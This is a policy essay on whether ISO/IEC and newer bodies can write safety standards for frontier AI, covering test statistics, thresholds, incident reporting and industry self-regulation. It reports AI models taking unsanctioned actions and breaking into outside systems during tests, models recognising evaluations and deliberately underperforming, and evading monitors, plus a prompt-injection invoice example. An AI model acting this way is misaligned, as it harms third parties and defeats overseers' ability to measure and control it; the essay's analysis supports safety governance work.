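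The largest gap is between a test result and a level of risk. Under risk standards, an analysis should end in an estimate of a harm's likelihood and severity. In aviation, for example, the accepted limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and an engineer can compare an aircraft's estimated failure rate with that limit. A frontier developer usually has a test score and a threshold described in words, and neither corresponds to a stated probability of a specific harm.

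In the trial described earlier, 10% of novices completed biological tasks with ordinary Internet searches and 40% did so with a model's help. To estimate the risk from this result, the developer needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, and how often someone who can do the test tasks would also manage every other step. If ten people a year try, and 1% of those who can do the tasks manage the rest, the model raises the expected rate from one attack a century to one every 25 years. If 10% manage the rest, the rate rises from one a decade to one every two and a half years. The risk is ten times greater in the second case, although the test result is the same.

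OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document than the one Ziosi and colleagues examined, partly connects test results to risk. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI says it estimates both severity and probability for three of its four categories of risk. But its published risk tiers describe what a model can do without giving a probability, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI gets from test results to an estimate of risk.

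Ziosi and colleagues read published policies and accept that companies may do more in private. Some of the 23 authors also work for organisations with an interest in standards, including MLCommons. However, anyone can check the paper's main finding against the frameworks.

### Ten parts, unevenly ready

The five tests of readiness (agreed terms, repeatable measurement, demonstrated practice, tolerable disagreement on values and content that will stay current for long enough) give very different results for different parts of a framework. These results are judgements, and the evidence for the harder ones follows.

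| Part | What a committee could write now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Definitions of common terms | One meaning of "risk" |
| Risk process | Steps, duties and records | Little |
| Test conditions | A list of facts to disclose | Items for new kinds of agent |
| Test statistics | Formulas and reporting rules | Agreed ways to handle related trials |
| Incident reporting | A common form | Agreement on what counts as an incident |
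| Dangerous-capability tests | General methods | Repeatable results; tasks that stay useful |
| Safeguard tests | Reporting of the testers' effort | A measure that survives new attacks |
| Capability thresholds | A duty to set and justify them | Shared measurements; agreement on acceptable risk |
| Loss of control | A few shared terms | Reliable tests of almost any kind |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A few shared terms | A repeatable measure; evidence outsiders can see |

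Vocabulary is easy to standardise, and inconsistent terms cause confusion. ISO uses "risk evaluation" to mean comparing a risk with a limit, while developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. Some developers count only *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and others don't say which kind of risk they mean.

A standard for the risk process could go further than ISO/IEC 42001 by using what the frameworks already contain. It could require a developer to decide before testing what result would stop a release. It could also require the developer to assess the risk before and after adding safeguards, as Microsoft does, and to separate the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them. The standard need not prescribe job titles, which already differ between developers. Anthropic gives the main decisions to a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive,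 while OpenAI has an advisory group of staff and a board committee.

### A hundred failures in a row

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times and fails every time. The developer shouldn't report that the model can't do it, because a model that succeeds occasionally could also fail 100 times in a row. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

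(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 trials the bound is about 3%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a slightly longer calculation gives a bound of about 4.7%.

Calculating a confidence bound on a model's success rate passes all the readiness tests. Two teams with the same data will get the same answer, and the formula will still apply after every current model has been replaced. A standard could fix the confidence level and require developers to publish the number of trials, the number of successes and the bound. It could also require them to count every run, including those made before they changed the prompt.

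The drafters would need a rule for trials that aren't independent. If the 100 trials are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and all attempts at a given task have the same outcome, the developer has only ten independent results, and the bound is about 26%.

Even if the calculation is perfect, the developer may have chosen the wrong task or not tested the model fully. A model might fail to design an experiment but be very good at explaining to a novice why one went wrong, which could matter more. The same model might succeed 30 times out of 100 with better software tools or more time. OpenAI allows for this by treating a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

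The formula also doesn't determine whether 3% is acceptable. At a success rate of 3%, someone who can try 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. That is alarming if each attempt takes a minute and failure has no consequences, but less so if each attempt takes a year and requires expensive equipment.

### Test conditions and incidents

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how the testers obtained it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model Internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records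 that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Nine in 43 is about 21%, but someone who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it for the rate to expect from a model with its safeguards on or without Internet access.

Testers don't always know the test conditions themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without Internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open Internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts which that search had missed, an omission it noticed only while collecting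 transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A standard could require testers to check whether a model can reach the Internet and to publish the answer, along with the tools it had, the number of attempts, the state of its safeguards and the exact version. The standard should not prescribe the settings themselves, because testing practices can change. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests when it tested Mythos 5, but AISI had dropped the practice by October. A disclosure requirement would still have applied after that change.

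Incident reports could use a common form for similar reasons. SC 42 has a project, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data such a report should contain. ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working group's draft. The standard may be finished before many governments are ready to use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports an assessment of 24 countries in which fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

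A reporting form doesn't determine what people must report. Under the definition Qiao and colleagues use, an incident has consequences such as injury, property loss or a violation of rights. A model that reached the open Internet by mistake and did nothing there would fall outside that definition, although other testers would want to know about it. OpenAI gives its internal safety response plan a broad scope and checks separately whether the law requires a report. A standard could likewise include a field for near misses and leave each country to decide who has to file.

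### Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards

Developers have already used several kinds of test for biological weapons risk. Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 by running trials with novices, testing how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and using LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A committee could standardise parts of these methods, such as how to choose a comparison group or how to report participant dropouts.

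The tasks themselves are much harder to standardise. Once a task is public, developers can train a model on it, deliberately or not, and a detailed biological task may also help an attacker. Tasks would be hard to keep secret during an ISO procedure, because dozens of countries comment on each draft.

Agreement on method is also very recent. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that government institutes from a network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, finished their first joint guidance on good practice at a meeting in July 2026. At that meeting they were still discussing how to test agents. China belongs to SC 42 but not to this network, so a text that suits all ten institutes might still meet objections in the committee.

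Safeguard tests are also hard to standardise because attackers adapt. Suppose a filter blocks all 1,000 harmful requests in a test set. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.3%. If someone then discovers that the filter misses requests written as poems, that figure no longer applies to the requests attackers send. A standard could still require testers to report how many people attacked the safeguard, how skilled they were, how long they had and what counted as success. Readers could then distinguish two days' work by five people from a month's work by 50, even if both teams reported finding nothing.

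Developers use red-teaming to discover new dangers and to test safeguards, often without saying which purpose a given exercise serves. A rule requiring them to report the purpose could fix this immediately.

### When a model recognises the test

More trials won't help if a model behaves differently in tests than in later use. The 3/n rule assumes that test behaviour is a fair sample of later behaviour. A model that recognised a test and deliberately failed 100 trials could produce a reassuring upper bound of 3% on its success rate, however often it could succeed outside the test.

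OpenAI allows for this problem in its risk tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can tell that it is being evaluated when prompted to, and may do slightly worse on purpose when instructed. A model in the second tier can reliably escape detection by many kinds of test and by monitors that read its reasoning. A good test result from such a model would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

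A standard could require developers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and how they looked for those signs. But there is no accepted way yet to adjust scores for this recognition, so even a carefully repeated test may measure the wrong thing.

### Thresholds: where science ends and values begin

The published thresholds for biological weapons differ when compared closely, although they look alike at first. The Anthropic and Meta wording below comes from the policies METR quoted in March 2025.

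| | OpenAI, second tier | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | Meta, critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Depends on the threat scenario |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Online resources of 2023 | What would be possible without frontier AI |
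| How much help counts | "Meaningful" assistance | Ability to "significantly assist" | The model would "uniquely enable" the scenario |
| To do what | Create known biological or chemical threats | Obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Carry out a scenario that could be catastrophic |

The choice of baseline matters because increases between models add up. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without AI, and each new model raises the previous success rate by a fifth. A developer that always compares a model with its predecessor will see a 20% increase every time and may never stop, even though the success rate reaches 43% by the eighth model. If it keeps the original baseline instead, it will see that the success rate has more than doubled by the fourth model. OpenAI and Anthropic each use a fixed year as their baseline, but not the same year. A standard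 could set a common date for every developer to report against.

Baselines are mostly a matter of convention. The other disagreements are of two kinds, one of which is scientific. Suppose two developers would both stop if a model doubled novices' success rate. One measures a rise from 10% to 40%, while the other tests the same model with different novices and tasks and measures a rise from 10% to 15%. They could swap participants and tasks and rerun the trial to find out why their results differ.

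Now suppose they agree that the rate rises to 40%, and one releases the model while the other holds it back. More data won't settle their disagreement, which is about how much danger other people should bear in return for the benefits. Microsoft explicitly considers whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, nor even a clear framework for deciding.

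When two companies reach opposite conclusions about a vague term like "meaningful assistance", an outsider can't tell whether they measured different things or tolerate different risks. A standard could require each developer to state the increase it measured and the limit it set as separate numbers, and to justify both. Governments could then see how far apart the limits are, though the standard wouldn't make them equal.

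Thresholds also change quickly. According to its August report, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. A committee that had copied the earlier versions into a draft would already have to revise them.

### Loss of control and faster AI research

Measurements of *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, are the least mature. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for risks from AI that improves itself, and says they may change substantially.

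Anthropic's August report argues in eight main claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, much as a safety case does for a vehicle. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The supporting claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". A committee could define these phrases, as the UN's climate panel does when it reserves "very unlikely" for chances of 10% or less. Readers would then know how confident Anthropic is, but not whether that confidence is justified.

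In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

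Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons, and METR's main reason weakens as models become more capable. This kind of assessment is far from a repeatable measurement. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept their conclusions.

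Outside assessment of this kind has a short history. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot is a useful precedent because it shows that competitors will submit to a common assessment, but a single pilot is weak support for an international rule.

How much AI speeds up AI research is hard to measure, even from inside the company developing it. METR had extensive access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it couldn't say for certain whether they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had.

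METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

Secrecy makes the problem worse for a standards body. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Experts from competing companies and countries can hardly reach consensus on how to interpret evidence that only one company and its reviewer are allowed to see.

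### What SC 42 is attempting

SC 42's main project on testing language models is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned Technical Specification that Singapore proposed for the committee's testing series. The ballot on the proposal closed in June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the start of the project to 12 September. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at the stage where a new project enters the programme, although the working group had prepared a draft. If the project takes 36 months, members will vote on the final text around September 2028.

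The proposed technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 covers systems that produce text from written prompts. It will set out how to test them with benchmarks and red-teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which reproduces the proposal, explains that the specification will state what a good assessment has to cover but will not fix quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. MLCommons is helping to work out what makes a benchmark useful.

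Leaving out a minimum number of trials is sensible because the right number depends on how rare a failure has to be. A developer worried about a one-in-a-thousand failure needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 30 for a one-in-ten failure. The drafters could instead require developers to report an upper bound on the failure rate, which would fit their plan to cover interpretation and documentation.

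The proposal's more serious limit is its scope. It confines red-teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A document about text inputs and outputs also seems a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a real computer during a test, as happened in the cases Anthropic reported. The proposal will help with chatbots first, and only indirectly with the main dangers in the frontier frameworks.

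A second effort is closer to those dangers, at least in its title. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), an event notice from May, describes Gealy as leading a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Committees use preliminary items to explore subjects that aren't yet mature enough for a formal project, so this one has no deadline like 42119-8's and doesn't commit SC 42 to publishing anything.

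Two other proposals differ widely in scope. China and several other countries are drafting guidance on risks from generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) calls this the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. A broader proposal, described in ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, would cover testing, bias, ethics and interoperability for language models in one International Standard, which could not be finished until its most disputed part was settled. The ballot on that proposal closed in December 2025.

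### Start now or wait?

The best reason to start now is that the procedure is long. If SC 42 turned its preliminary item into a project in early 2027 and took 36 months, members would vote on the final text in early 2030. Waiting three years for better tests would delay the vote until 2033. Agreeing on terms and reporting rules early would also make the research easier, because laboratories could compare results in the meantime.

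Governments already rely on the frameworks, too. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. Officials who receive such documents from several companies have to compare them without common terms or a common way to report tests. Developers are also increasingly asking for standard methods, according to the proposal for 42119-8.

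Those who favour waiting can reply that a weak standard may do more harm than none. A company could test a model's written answers under 42119-8, then cite the result to reassure customers who use the same model as an agent with access to their bank accounts. Some customers would be reassured despite any disclaimers. If a law cited the standard, it would be even harder to replace, and developers might focus on its tests while new dangers went unexamined.

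Experts are also scarce. Gealy edits 42119-8, leads the preliminary item, co-edits the European standard on AI risk management, and co-wrote the comparison with the frontier frameworks. It is useful to have someone who knows all of these documents, but if one person is doing this much of the work, a few more frontier projects could easily take experts away from the research that would make the tests reliable.

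The case for waiting is convincing for thresholds, loss of control and AI that speeds up research, because three more years might change what a sensible standard would contain. It is much weaker for the 3/n rule or a list of test conditions, which would look much the same in 2030. Dangerous-capability tests fall in between, and a committee could find out fairly easily whether they are ready. Government institutes held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. They could each test the same model separately, under the same written instructions, and publish how far their results differ. If one institute found a success rate of 5% and another found 40%, SC 42 would know it was too early to write the standard, and the institutes could investigate why their results differed.

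## Could newer bodies write frontier standards instead?

SC 42 may not vote until 2028 on the final text of its specification for testing language models, and several newer organisations want to write rules for frontier models sooner. They include a foundation that turns standards into tests, a network of government institutes, and a proposed private regulator that three leading developers would set up for their own industry.

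A newer body could supplement ISO and IEC by doing work they leave undone, such as writing a test. Replacing them would be harder, because governments and companies would have to use the new body's rules in place of international standards. In either role, its success depends on how fast it works, how well its staff know frontier models, whether outsiders accept its authority, how many countries it reaches, and what happens to companies that ignore it.

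### From an ISO clause to a test

The Appia Foundation plans to supplement ISO and IEC. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 as a "connecting layer" between global standards and practical assessments. Appia will publish two layers of specifications. As their names suggest, the Requirements and Guidance layer covers what a company should do, and the Assessment Enablement layer helps an assessor check whether the company has done it.

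One control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to document how it tests an AI system and the criteria it uses. For an AI agent that pays invoices, Appia could make this checkable roughly as follows:

| Document | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Document your tests and the criteria for using them |
| Appia, Requirements and Guidance | Test whether instructions hidden in an invoice can make the agent pay the wrong account; show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such invoices succeed |
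| Appia, Assessment Enablement | Give the released version its usual tools and 300 new invoices with hidden instructions; pass it only if it never pays the wrong account |

An auditor with only the ISO clause could accept any agent whose tests are well documented, while an assessor with the Appia text would fail an agent that paid one wrong account. But the ISO standard doesn't set the 1% limit, so Appia's members would have to choose it, which gives them the power that regulatory intermediaries usually have.

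Appia also wants companies to reuse each other's evidence, which it calls *evidence pass-through*. Suppose 200 companies build agents on the same model, and each would need 40 hours to test the model. If the model's developer proves once that the model meets the relevant criteria, the 200 companies together save 8,000 hours and can concentrate on the parts they added. But a mistake in the developer's evidence would affect all 200, and someone would still have to test each finished agent.

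Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic or Meta. None is a government or a civil society group. Appia has no legal power, but its members could give its criteria some force through contracts, and so could insurers. The chief executive of Armilla AI, another member, said that shared criteria would let underwriters price AI risk. A company without evidence that it meets the criteria might then pay more for cover, or not get any.

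When Appia launched, it had a white paper but had not yet written its specifications. Its legal home, the Joint Development Foundation, took the finished specification for SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, through ISO's procedure for outside submissions, and it became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. A stable Appia specification could follow the same path, but specifications that change every few months would be better kept at Appia.

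MLCommons is further along, since it already publishes benchmarks and works with SC 42, but it can't make anyone run them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three policy experts, proposes that AI developers pay, through a body such as MLCommons, for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This would suit a consortium better than setting safety limits, because outsiders can inspect a testing tool more easily than they can judge why a group of companies chose a particular limit.

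The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, has the opposite strengths. Its members know the dangers of frontier models first-hand and could quickly draft the common list of warning signs that Pistillo wants. But a list written by developers alone would have little authority with anyone else until governments and academics had reviewed it. Both organisations would supplement ISO and IEC.

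### Government institutes

Government institutes test frontier models themselves, which no standards committee does. In 2024, in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort argued that they were well placed to help write standards for frontier safety. They have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries, and enough standing to bring companies and researchers together at home. She proposed three models for their involvement:

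1. *Seoul Declaration signatories.* The institutes would work within the group of ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in May 2024. It includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.
2. *The signatories and China.* This would bring in the other country with leading AI developers.
3. *Globally inclusive.* Any country could take part.

Fort did not think that governments had to choose only one. The three could run side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

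The first model should be the fastest and has plenty of expertise, but it can't bind Chinese developers and gives most of the world no say. The third has the best claim to represent everyone, but would probably be slow for the same reasons as ISO. If every member must accept a text and each has a 95% chance of doing so, ten members will all accept it 60% of the time, but 48 members only about 9% of the time. Adding an eleventh member with a 50% chance of accepting would cut the 60% to 30%. Real objections aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, and ISO avoids the problem by not requiring unanimity. Still, adding one reluctant power can lower the chance of agreement as much as adding a dozen agreeable countries, which is the difficulty with the second model.

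The institutes' ten-member network is now close to the first model, although it includes Kenya, which did not sign the Seoul Declaration. The network finished its joint guidance on testing about 20 months after its first joint test. That is faster than most ISO projects, but not quick for a small group of like-minded governments writing non-binding advice.

A much narrower version of the second model may also be emerging. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*). The two countries would first need to agree on which incidents qualify. Both belong to SC 42, which is already working on a common form for incident reports, so the committee could supply the form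 and the two governments could decide when to send it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. OpenAI credits CAISI and the UK's AISI with concrete improvements to its systems (OpenAI). In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* called for the government to make CAISI its main institution for frontier safety. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, but OpenAI bases its praise on specific work by the two institutes on assessing dangerous abilities and on safeguards against biological misuse.

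The institutes' weak point is access to models, which, according to the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, each company grants at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. An institute that depends on such access has a reason to avoid writing rules that developers would hate, and it might be unable to tell a standards committee what it found. The institutes are therefore more useful to ISO and IEC as a source of tested methods than as rivals, unless their governments give them a legal right to inspect models.

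### What developers report about themselves

The Hiroshima reporting framework reaches across borders without setting any limits. In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 group of rich democracies adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions. It then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, to create a way for organisations to report publicly on how they carry them out. Reporting is voluntary. The second version, launched in late May 2026, groups the questions under seven themes:

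- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- transparency;
- internal governance and incidents;
- showing where content came from;
- research and investment;
- wider human and global interests.

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025 (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, *Inside AI risk management*, 2026). The higher total doesn't show that more frontier developers are reporting, because the OECD had simplified the form to attract smaller firms and widened it to cover more of the supply chain. A fuller OECD analysis will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

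The main improvement is that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see what each one means by it. For example, if 20 organisations tick a box for outside testing, their explanations might show that one hired two people for a week and another gave a team of 30 access for two months.

Companies don't have to use the same methods, however, so their reports are easier to compare than the safety work they describe. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mentions "structured scorecards" and a "holistic assessment" of risks before release. Another company could use the same terms and score the same model quite differently. Ziosi and colleagues made a similar complaint about the word "holistic" in developers' safety frameworks.

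Publicity is the framework's only means of enforcement. A false report could embarrass a company if someone outside it found out. The framework could help standards committees by showing which practices are already common, one of the tests of whether an issue is established. It cannot replace the committees, because it records what organisations say they do and does not specify what they should do.

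### OpenAI's plan for global standards

OpenAI set out a more ambitious scheme on 21 September 2026 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It wants the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for frontier models, with particular attention to *recursive self-improvement*, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process, building on safety institutes in ten other countries, including Japan, India and Kenya. China is not on the list of countries in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026).

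The plan covers three areas, which differ a great deal in how ready they are.

The first is *measuring AI-run research*, which means tracking how much progress a company is making towards self-improving AI and how much of its research already runs without people. Even a simple count can mislead. Suppose AI agents carried out 900 of a company's 1,000 experiments last month, but people chose the question for nine of its ten projects. The share of autonomous research is 90% by experiments and 10% by projects. A standard could require both figures, but experts don't yet agree on which would give warning of a dangerous acceleration.

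The second area is *human oversight*, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. This is closer to an ordinary process rule. For instance, a standard could require a review whenever an agent tries to change the software that monitors it, and an auditor could check the logs for such attempts and whether anyone responded. The hard part is writing a list of triggers that catches the serious cases without sending reviewers too many harmless ones.

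The third is *incident reporting*, with common levels of severity. An OpenAI official told Curi that the company wants it to cover failures in test settings as well as in real use. OpenAI's own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models, during a security test. Earlier that month, its head of global affairs had proposed that a developer should promptly notify an organisation in writing if a model gets around its security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This rule is clear enough for a lawyer to apply, but it would leave out near misses, such as a model that got past the controls and then stopped.

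OpenAI stresses that its standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The company compares this to aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. The comparison is good, but it supports stronger requirements than OpenAI asks for internationally. Shared standards work in aviation because approval is compulsory and national authorities refuse to let unsafe aircraft fly. Most countries have no such requirement for frontier AI.

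OpenAI can reply that it also wants compulsory rules, but at the national level. Lehane's post asks Congress for mandatory safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Altman had also suggested a source of international pressure in July, when he proposed a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Losing access to the best models would be a serious penalty, but threatening it would make the standards look like a condition of doing business with American companies. That could make it harder for the forum to gain other governments' trust.

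OpenAI went further on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to an AI-assisted summary of the post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each new threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going on. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and what would count as passing.

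As with the two factories that share a lake, a developer that holds back alone loses out while its competitors gain. But without an agreed threshold or a way to check who respects it, a developer could sign up to a common rule and carry on much as before.

If governments adopted OpenAI's standards directly, they would bypass ISO and IEC for the most capable models, at least for a while. OpenAI has not ruled out passing its standards to SC 42 later, and it takes part in both efforts.

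### A private regulator for the frontier

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a body of their own. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who on 14 July 2026 called for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

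By late July the White House was reviewing a proposal along these lines, but it then stalled. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

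Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of that report. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should keep their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. It would also define which models count as frontier models. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to do all the testing frontier models need, but nobody has settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

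What the companies now plan differs from FINRA in the respects that make FINRA effective:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | The SEC supervises it | US-led, with a FINRA-style structure | None |
| Who has to take part | Brokers who deal with the public, by law | Volunteers at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
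| What happens to those who refuse | They can't legally trade with the public | Eventually, they couldn't release the model there | Undecided |

An AI developer could leave the Standards Authority on the day it failed a test, whereas a broker can't leave FINRA and carry on trading. The developer's rivals might publicise its departure, and some customers might care, but it would weigh this against the value of releasing a model months early.

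The Authority would still have advantages over ISO. It would need the agreement of three companies instead of dozens of countries, and those companies have the models, the test results and many of the people who understand them. They could share evidence with one another that they would never show an ISO committee. Even just getting the three competitors to report incidents on the same form would be useful, and the Authority could do that within months.

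It could also run short of independent experts. The people under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Some of those under discussion had not been approached, so neither may get the job. But if the Authority accredited METR as an auditor while METR's founder advised the Authority, outsiders would reasonably question whether it could oversee METR independently.

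### Is it a cartel?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

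The charge rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If meeting the Authority's rules costs a developer $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Larger companies could therefore benefit from supporting an expensive rule that does little for safety, because it would hurt their smaller competitors more.

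Lehane answers that frontier requirements should fall on the handful of well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems, not on start-ups or small developers. The Authority seems likely to begin that way, since Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round. This deals with the cost but not with Gomez's question about who takes part. The founders would write the rules and choose the threshold at which they apply, and a developer outside the first round would have no say in either but would have to comply once its models crossed that threshold. Reserving seats for such companies would help, as would a majority of governors from outside the industry, which FINRA already has.

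The word "cartel" is also a serious charge because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold products back, and OpenAI wants shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Preventing a catastrophe is a far better reason to coordinate than raising prices, but competition authorities would see the same three companies coordinating in either case. A government that supervised the agreement could check which reason the companies had.

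The article for the Council on Foreign Relations focuses more on financial conflicts of interest. It compares developers who fund their own evaluators with companies that paid the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors may not be enough to prevent such conflicts, because over time they can acquire interests of their own in the industry. The article proposes separating specifications, testing equipment and evaluation. Only non-industry money would pay for the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", while industry would pay for the testing equipment.

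Hassabis defended industry funding by arguing that a testing body needs first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power. Having separate bodies write specifications and run tests answers most of this argument, since writing a specification takes far less computing than running tests. The shortage of staff remains. If most people who can judge a frontier test work for a developer, a specification body with no industry money will still have to hire them or listen to them.

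Others object that the Authority would be private and American. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the EU and 21 countries asked for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. Addressing the UN Security Council a day later, Altman said his company would slow down and asked for standards both within countries and between them. These positions are further apart than they sound, because oversight means that someone outside a company can look at what it is doing and object, and a standard can exist without anyone having that right.

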